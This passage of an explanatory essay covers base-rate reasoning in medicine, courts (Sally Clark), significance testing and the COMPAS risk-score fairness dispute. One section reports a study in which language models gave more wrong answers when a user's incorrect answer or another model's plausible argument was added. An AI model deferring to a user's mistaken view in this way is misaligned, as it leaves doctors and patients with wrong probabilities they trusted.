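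A randomised trial described by Whiting and colleagues supports the nested-sets account more strongly. People given only percentages answered correctly 23% of the time, compared with 68% when they also saw a picture. With counts, the figures were 48% without a picture and 73% with one. However, the picture may have helped because people could read the counts from it.

Weber and colleagues studied why so many people fail even when they are given counts. Many participants converted the counts back into percentages and then got stuck in the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues compare this to the *Einstellung effect*, in which people keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available. The participants may have learned from years of school mathematics that probability problems call for percentages and a formula.

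### A mother on trial

Courts face the same reasoning problem. In the *prosecutor's fallacy*, a prosecutor presents evidence that would be very improbable if the defendant were innocent, and concludes that the defendant is very probably guilty. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) discusses a case in which two zipper pull tabs were consistent with each other and the prosecutor told the court that a match by chance was very unlikely. Even if a chance match was very unlikely, the probability that the defendant was innocent also depends on the other evidence.

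The error contributed to a notorious case in England, that of Sally Clark, a solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly, in 1996 and 1998. A jury convicted her of murder in 1999, after the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. This figure was easy to mistake for the chance that she was innocent, and some newspapers made that mistake.

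Meadow had squared the chance of one cot death in such a family, 1 in 8,543. Squaring is correct only if the two deaths are independent, and a shared genetic or environmental cause could make a second death much more likely after a first. But even a correct figure would have been the probability of two deaths given that nobody had killed the children. The jury already knew that both children were dead and needed to know the probable cause.

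Murdering two of one's own babies is also extremely rare. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths are 4.5 to 9 times as common as double infant murders. If these were the only explanations, the chance that two such deaths were natural would be 82% to 90% before any medical evidence. The Court of Appeal overturned Clark's conviction in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results.

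It is difficult for an expert on DNA or zippers to give the probability of innocence given the evidence, because she does not know how strong the rest of the case is. Some writers have suggested that expert witnesses give this probability to avoid the fallacy, much as advocates of predictive values would have doctors do. She can instead testify how many times more probable the match is if the prosecution is right than if the defence is right, which is a likelihood ratio. The jury then has to combine this ratio with the rest of the evidence, and experiments with doctors suggest that many jurors would struggle to do so.

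### Significance tests

Scientists use significance tests to decide whether data are evidence of an effect, for example whether a drug works. As Harrell points out in *Clinicians’ Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities*, these tests have the same structure as diagnostic ones:

| Diagnostic test | Significance test |
|---|---|
| The person has the disease | The effect is real |
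| Positive result | Statistically significant result |
| Sensitivity | Power: the probability of a significant result if the effect is real |
| One minus specificity | Type I error rate: the probability of a significant result if there is no effect |
| PPV | The probability that a significant finding is true |

Researchers usually set the type I error rate, the probability of a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, at 5%. Concluding from this that only 5% of significant findings are false transposes the conditional, which is the same mistake the doctors who answered 95% made.

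John Ioannidis worked out the actual proportion in his 2005 paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Let *R* be the number of real effects for every non-existent one among the hypotheses that scientists in a field test. Then

PPV = (power × *R*) / (power × *R* + type I error rate)

Suppose scientists test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so *R* is 0.1. With a power of 80%, they find 80 of the real effects. With a type I error rate of 5%, they also get 50 significant results where there is no effect. The PPV is 80/130, or 62%, so more than a third of the significant findings are false. If the studies are small and their power is only 20%, the PPV falls to 20/70, or 29%.

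Ioannidis also allowed for bias, such as choosing whichever analysis gives a significant result. If bias turns 30% of the results that should have been non-significant into significant ones, the 80%-power studies produce 86 true findings and 335 false ones, a PPV of 20%. Much of the pessimism in his title comes from this allowance for bias. The formula is just Bayes' theorem, but *R* has to be assumed because nobody has a list of true hypotheses from which to measure it, and the amount of bias is also an assumption.

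People often confuse the type I error rate with the *p-value*, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Harrell himself first wrote that the p-value was one minus specificity, then corrected his post after the statistician Sander Greenland replied that this was "just wrong". A p-value is calculated from one data set and varies between data sets, whereas an error rate is a property of a test and a study design over a long series of data sets.

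In diagnostic terms, a p-value is closer to one patient's laboratory reading than to the test's false positive rate. The 62% from Ioannidis's formula, by contrast, is an average over all significant findings, just as an ordinary PPV averages over strong and weak positive results. A finding with a p-value of 0.0001 is usually stronger evidence than one with a p-value of 0.049, but someone who knows only that both are "significant" cannot tell which is stronger. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage note that researchers and even some textbooks misread a p-value of 1% as a 1% probability that there is no effect.

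### Language models

Doctors and patients can now ask a language model to do the calculation. Models have improved quickly on textbook problems. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs, taken from experiments on human biases. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten.

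Unfamiliar wording can still cause mistakes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight newer models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96% on 50 standard probability exercises but 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones, where the best, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84%. Models solved famous puzzles almost perfectly, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers retold the same puzzles as different stories.

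One of the 20 problems, published in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), is a non-medical base-rate problem. A basket contains 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man who can tell the colours apart by touch with 85% accuracy picks an apple and calls it green. In 60 typical picks, he would correctly call 5.1 green apples green and wrongly call 8.1 red ones green, so the chance that the apple is green is 5.1/13.2, or 39%. Most of the other counterintuitive problems concern topics like coin sequences and dice, so the 59% doesn't measure performance on base-rate problems specifically. It is also weak evidence of how today's best models would do, because developers have released stronger ones since the study.

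When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the question and presented it as the user's opinion, the models' accuracy fell by 11%. It fell by 34% when the wrong answer came with a plausible argument written by another model. Every model was affected. A doctor who asks a model to confirm that a positive result means a 95% chance of disease may therefore be less likely to get the right answer than one who gives only the figures.

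Models also may not explain their answers with counts, the format that helps people most. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, gave reasoning models a children's puzzle about a hidden card. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time, but the cat says it is somewhere else. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it is not. In 100 cases, the cat would deny having the card 18 times when it was there and 9 times when it was not, so the card is probably next to the cat. The models did not use counts like these unless Araya asked for them, and then only inconsistently. A user who wants to check a model's answer can ask for a table of counts for 1,000 people.

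### Error rates or predictive values in the classroom?

*Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* (Brose, Binder and colleagues, 2023) compared counts grouped by disease with counts grouped by test result. In the experiment, 109 adults watched videos of a doctor explaining test results to a patient. In one version of a thyroid case, the doctor said that 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and that the scan is abnormal in 20 of those 50 and in 110 of the other 950. In the other version, she said that the scan is abnormal in 130 of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have cancer. The participants then had to say how many people with an abnormal scan have cancer.

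After one viewing, 10% of participants answered correctly when the doctor had started from the disease, and 72% did when she had started from the test result. Correct answers took a median of 106 seconds in the first case and 14.5 seconds in the second. A diagram with the counts in both directions raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 37% in the first case but lowered it from 72% to 61% in the second, perhaps because the extra numbers confused people.

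This is good evidence that doctors should tell patients the predictive values. It is much weaker evidence about what doctors should learn, because participants did better with the version that contained the answer. They only had to remember "20 of 130", whereas in the other version they had to add 20 and 110 first. If the question had been how many people with cancer have an abnormal scan, participants would probably have done better with the other version.

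Doctors also see patients whose risk differs from that of the people in a study. A doctor who knows the error rates, and assumes they still hold, can redo the count with the new prevalence. A doctor who knows only the predictive values also needs to know the study's prevalence and remember how to adjust the odds.

Training in this kind of counting appears to work. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant from percentages, when guessing among the four answers offered would have produced about 25%. After they learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies, 87% answered correctly. The improvement is too large to be chance, but a test soon after a lesson doesn't show what doctors remember a year later.

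Odds and likelihood ratios seem harder to reason with than natural frequencies, even though they make the formula shorter. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial with 329 medical and psychology students, 36% found the right PPV with natural frequencies and 22% with odds and likelihood ratios. Among the psychology students alone, neither format was clearly better.

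The evidence therefore favours giving patients the predictive values directly, as counts in a group at similar risk. If schools teach doctors sensitivity and specificity at all, the evidence favours starting with counts of people before introducing the formula. Harrell would rather schools spent the time on estimating the probability of disease directly. Poor results with percentages support his complaint that the usual teaching fails, but the gynaecologists' results suggest that better teaching of error rates could fix much of the problem.

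A randomised trial could decide between these approaches. It would teach one group of medical students to combine error rates with a prevalence by counting people, and another to read predictive values from a cohort or a risk calculator and adjust them when the prevalence changes. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* reports a similar trial, but it compared two ways of calculating predictive values from the same error rates. Both groups would need the same number of practice problems, because *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* found that practice alone can help about as much as brief training.

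The students would take the test several months later. Some cases would have the same prevalence as the original study and others a much higher or lower one, and the students would also choose between two diagnostic tests for a patient. They should estimate the probability and say what they would do next, as doctors did in a trial by Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, because an inaccurate estimate does little harm if it leads to the right action. If the students who had learned predictive values did as well when the prevalence changed, there would be little reason to keep teaching future clinicians sensitivity and specificity. If they did well only at the original prevalence, Clyde Schechter would be right to defend teaching the error rates.

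## When groups differ in prevalence: equal error rates or equal predictive values?

The exercise ECG had a lower PPV in the community than in the clinic, but nobody would call that unfair. When the two groups are black and white defendants and a positive result can lead to jail, people disagree about which numbers should be equal. Some want equal error rates, which condition on the outcome, while others want equal predictive values, which condition on the prediction.

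### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. It gives a score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire about matters such as earlier arrests, employment and drug use, but not race. In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It counted a defendant as having reoffended if the police arrested him for a new crime within two years. The following figures come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score above 4 as positive:

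| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Reoffended** | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| **True positives** | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positives** | 805 | 349 |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **Sensitivity** | 72% | 52% |
| **PPV** | 63% | 59% |
| **NPV** | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica conditioned on the outcome. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it missed 48% of the white defendants and 28% of the black ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

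Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected this conclusion. Its *Response to ProPublica* compared defendants with the same classification rather than the same outcome. Flagged black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend, so a positive result meant much the same for both groups. The predictive values in the table are only roughly equal, but they differ far less than the error rates.

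The choice of cut-off does not explain the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as positive, false positives were three times as common among black defendants as among white ones.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. As in a case-control study, this makes prevalence and PPV too high but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

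### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the unequal error rates followed from the roughly equal predictive values. True positives make up a share of each group equal to prevalence × sensitivity. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying these gives the false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − prevalence gives them as a share of the people who do not reoffend:

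false positive rate = prevalence/(1 − prevalence) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 70% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool flags 350 of them. For the PPV to be 60%, the tool must also flag 233 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 47%. In the other group, 300 people reoffend, and the tool flags 210 of them, along with 140 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of 20%.

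A developer could change which measure differs between the groups, but could not make sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV all equal. If the tool kept its PPV at 60% and its false positive rate fell to 20% in the group with more reoffending, it would detect only 30% of that group's reoffenders. If it had a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, its PPV would be 78% in the group with more reoffending and 60% in the other. The only real exception is a tool with no false positives, which has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group.

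The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from prevalence. If PPV and sensitivity had matched the tool's overall values (61% and 63%) in both groups, the false positive rates would have been 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points. ProPublica found a gap of 21 points.

### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about probabilities, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

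- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the condition, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the condition receive the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not have the condition receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or the scores predict every outcome perfectly. This is because calibrated scores average out to the group's prevalence, as *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) explains. If 500 of 1,000 people reoffend, the scores of all 1,000 add up to 500. If the reoffenders average 60%, their scores add up to 300, so the other 500 people's scores must add up to 200, an average of 40%.

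In a group where 300 of 1,000 people reoffend, the scores add up to 300. If reoffenders again average 60%, their scores add up to 180, which leaves 120 for the other 700 people, an average of 17%. The averages for people who do not reoffend can match across groups only if both are zero, which means that every reoffender has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can almost meet all three conditions only if the groups have almost equal prevalence or prediction is almost perfect. The theorem applies equally to a judge's own risk estimates.

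Calibrated scores can nevertheless give equal error rates at a single cut-off. Suppose half of one group reoffends, and its members score either 80% or 20%. In the other group, 30% reoffend, and the scores are 63% and 10%. If the scores are calibrated, a cut-off of 50% gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The PPVs are then 80% and 63%, as Chouldechova's formula implies.

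Such a match would be a coincidence. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that training without a fairness requirement tends to produce scores calibrated by group in many settings. The closer these scores come to the best possible ones, the more strongly they violate the equal-error condition.

### The innocent person's complaint

The best argument for equal error rates is the effect of unequal ones on people who would not have reoffended. In Broward County, such a person had a 45% chance of being flagged if he was black and a 23% chance if he was white. Kleinberg and colleagues write that people in the group with higher scores "have done nothing to warrant" them.

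Chouldechova works out what this could mean for sentencing. If flagged defendants got 30 months and everyone else got six, then at the Broward error rates, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve five months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. That gap is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the 24 months that a flag adds to a sentence.

One reply is that a judge cannot know in advance who would not reoffend. That matters when she decides one defendant's case, but a legislature considering the tool can still ask how it classifies people who turn out to be harmless, as a health service does with a screening test.

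The law professor Deborah Hellman offers a more theoretical defence in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive values bear on what we should believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do. In one of her examples, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby has been sleeping. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one.

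Hellman therefore compares the two error rates within each group. COMPAS had a higher false positive rate than false negative rate for black defendants (45% and 28%), but the reverse was true for white defendants (23% and 48%). This looks as if the courts were applying a criminal standard of proof to white defendants and a weaker one to black defendants.

She accepts that the appearance is misleading, because the ratio also depends on how strong the evidence is against people in each group. She treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate, not proof of unfairness. The data may be biased, or the tool may be *compounding injustice*. If black children attended worse schools and left earlier, and leaving early predicts reoffending, a court that uses schooling to predict reoffending makes them suffer again for the earlier injustice.

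Her distinction between belief and action is sound, but it supports equal error rates less than she suggests. A decision threshold already reflects how bad each kind of error is. A court that has set one still needs to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is a question about belief. Her argument about compounding injustice is stronger and does not depend on this distinction.

### The same risk, the same treatment

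A judge who treats people with equal scores alike will treat them unfairly if equal scores don't mean equal risks. COMPAS scores did not mean the same risk for men and women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that more than 60% of men with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with fewer than 50% of women. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that ignored sex would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

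Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that courts should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. They point out that this generally produces unequal error rates. The invented heart attack model, which used this approach in both settings, had a false positive rate of 24% in the general practice and 61% in the diabetes clinic.

Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people near the threshold, but error rates also count people far above and below it. Suppose the police begin arresting more black people for minor drug offences, which adds 1,000 low-risk black defendants to the Broward data. If COMPAS flags none of them and none reoffends, the false positive rate for black defendants falls from 45% to 29%, even though the tool is no fairer to anyone and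 the police are treating black people worse.

Forcing the rates to be equal can also do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County and supposed that a court detains anyone with a risk of at least 25%. The least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates would be to use thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (Their 2018 paper prints these figures the other way round, but its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a threshold fits only this order.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk but release a black defendant with a 30% risk. If most victims of violence live in the same community as the offender, much of the harm from the lenient threshold would fall on black neighbourhoods.

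Removing information from the predictions can also equalise the rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually removed information that distinguished high-risk from low-risk black defendants until the false positive rate for black defendants matched the rate for white defendants. By then, the AUROC for black defendants was 0.57, barely better than chance.

Hellman disputes the reasoning about communities. In her view, protecting other black people from crime does not make up for unfairness to the black defendants whom the tool scores. But her reply only works if the court treated those defendants unfairly, and Corbett-Davies and Goel deny that a single threshold is unfair.

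These arguments do not justify Northpointe's original defence, because equal PPVs are open to the same objection. The heart attack model's PPV also differed between the practice and the clinic. A court that applied one threshold to accurate risks would usually find that both PPVs and error rates differed between groups.

Calibration within groups avoids that objection but is a weak guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by their neighbourhood's default rate. If black and white people in each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank can still refuse loans to nearly all black applicants, including those whose income and credit history would have shown they could repay.

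### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden tries to settle which measures fairness requires by finding a predictor that is obviously fair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. The predictor reads the label, uses it as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

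| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| **People whose coin lands heads** | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 40% |
| **Sensitivity** | 90% | 60% |
| **PPV** | 75% | 60% |
| **NPV** | 88% | 60% |

All four measures differ between the rooms, even though the prevalence of heads is the same. Yet nobody has treated the people in room B unfairly, since the predictor uses only the coins and no method could do better. Hedden concludes that fairness requires neither equal error rates nor equal predictive values. Of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, he rules out all but calibration within groups as requirements of fairness. He does not claim that a calibrated predictor must be fair, and he allows that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness.

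Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas most predictions about a person come from data on similar people. They argue that a criterion could be unnecessary for coins but necessary for predictions based on similar people. Hedden partly anticipates this objection. He imagines using a calibrated algorithm to score people on any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and then assigning them to rooms at random. Error rates could still differ between the rooms without anyone being treated unfairly because of their room.

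But random assignment only partly addresses the objection, because race can affect where people grew up or how often the police stop them, and a randomly assigned room can't. Hedden acknowledges this difference and says he needs only one fair predictor with unequal error rates to show that fairness doesn't always require equal ones. His example is enough for that, but it doesn't show that the gap in Broward County was harmless.

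Other critics question calibration's special status. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for people in different groups. Everybody belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated within all of them. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. A score of 7 meant about the same for black and white defendants on average, but a judge could not assume it meant the same for a black woman and a white man. This is the reference class problem again, and Hu argues that it affects the other group measures too.

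In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that people do not usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it is uncalibrated, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Another response is to require less than calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates even when prevalence differs. It requires only that each group's prevalence lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. But scores that meet this condition can be far from the actual rates of reoffending. Scores of 10% and 90% would span a prevalence of 30% even if only half of the people with a score of 90% reoffended, so a judge could not read a score as the probability of reoffending.

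### Arrests are not offences

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used arrests as the reference standard, but some people commit crimes without being caught. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch 90% of the reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second. Measured by arrests, prevalence would be 36% in the first group and 24% in the second, a difference due entirely to policing.

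A score calibrated to these arrests would hide the problem. If the police are equally likely to catch each reoffender within a group, a 30% chance of arrest means a 33% chance of reoffending in the heavily policed group and a 50% chance in the other. A court that treated people with the same score alike would be too harsh on the heavily policed group. The error rates would also be wrong, since flagged people who reoffended without being caught would count as false positives.

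Courts recognised this difficulty long before COMPAS. Hellman cites a 1976 case in which Oklahoma defended a higher drinking age for men by pointing to their arrests for drunk driving. Justice Brennan suspected that the police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home.

Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe depend less on policing. In Broward County, the police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. So some of the difference in prevalence is probably real, but neither pair of measures can show how much, because both are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct.

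### Fairness measures for clinical models

In medicine a positive result often leads to help, so the patient with the strongest complaint may be one whose disease the model missed. Researchers have mostly compared error rates. Of the 12 studies in *Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023) that applied fairness measures to models built on health records, nine used error rates and one used calibration. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) found a similar pattern in a larger review, where only nine assessments included calibration.

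In a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness measures for clinical prediction models across 42 publications. Many depended on a cut-off, which makes the result hard to interpret if nobody had a clinical reason for choosing that cut-off. Only one was explicitly about clinical usefulness.

Other recent work supports Corbett-Davies and Goel's point that unequal error rates do not necessarily mean the model is faulty. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) notes that if scores are calibrated across two groups, differences in the usual measures follow directly from differences in the score distributions. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, focus on calibration within subgroups but say that the right measure depends on what doctors will use the model for.

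Net benefit can help show whether a model does better, in each group, than treating everyone or treating nobody. Requiring it to be equal across groups would make no sense, because a perfect model's net benefit equals the prevalence. It would be 0.10 in a group where 10% have the disease and 0.02 in a group where 2% do. After measuring the trade-offs between fairness and performance, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) reaches the related conclusion that researchers should use fairness measures to monitor a model only if they can relate those measures to the effects of the treatment or other action that the model leads to.

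### What mathematics cannot decide

No imperfect tool can satisfy all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions when groups differ in prevalence. Researchers can investigate whether arrest records exaggerate a difference between groups or whether a score is calibrated for women. But they cannot use proofs or data to determine whether fairness is owed mainly to people with the same estimated risk or to people who would go on to behave in the same way. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Policymakers often leave the choice open. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky complain that guidelines for AI give little help in choosing between versions of fairness.

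More accurate tools can make the conflict smaller, however. In the example with prevalences of 50% and 30%, raising the PPV from 60% to 90% in both groups, with the same sensitivity, would lower the false positive rate from 47% to 8% in the first group and from 20% to 3% in the second. Hellman thinks developers could make tools more accurate by using race to decide which other facts are relevant, and argues that American law allows this more often than developers assume.

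Governments can also change what happens to people who are flagged. Hellman endorses the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's proposal to offer them support instead of jailing them. A false positive would then mean that someone received help he did not need, and the reoffenders whom the tool missed would have more reason to complain. In Broward County, it missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of black reoffenders.
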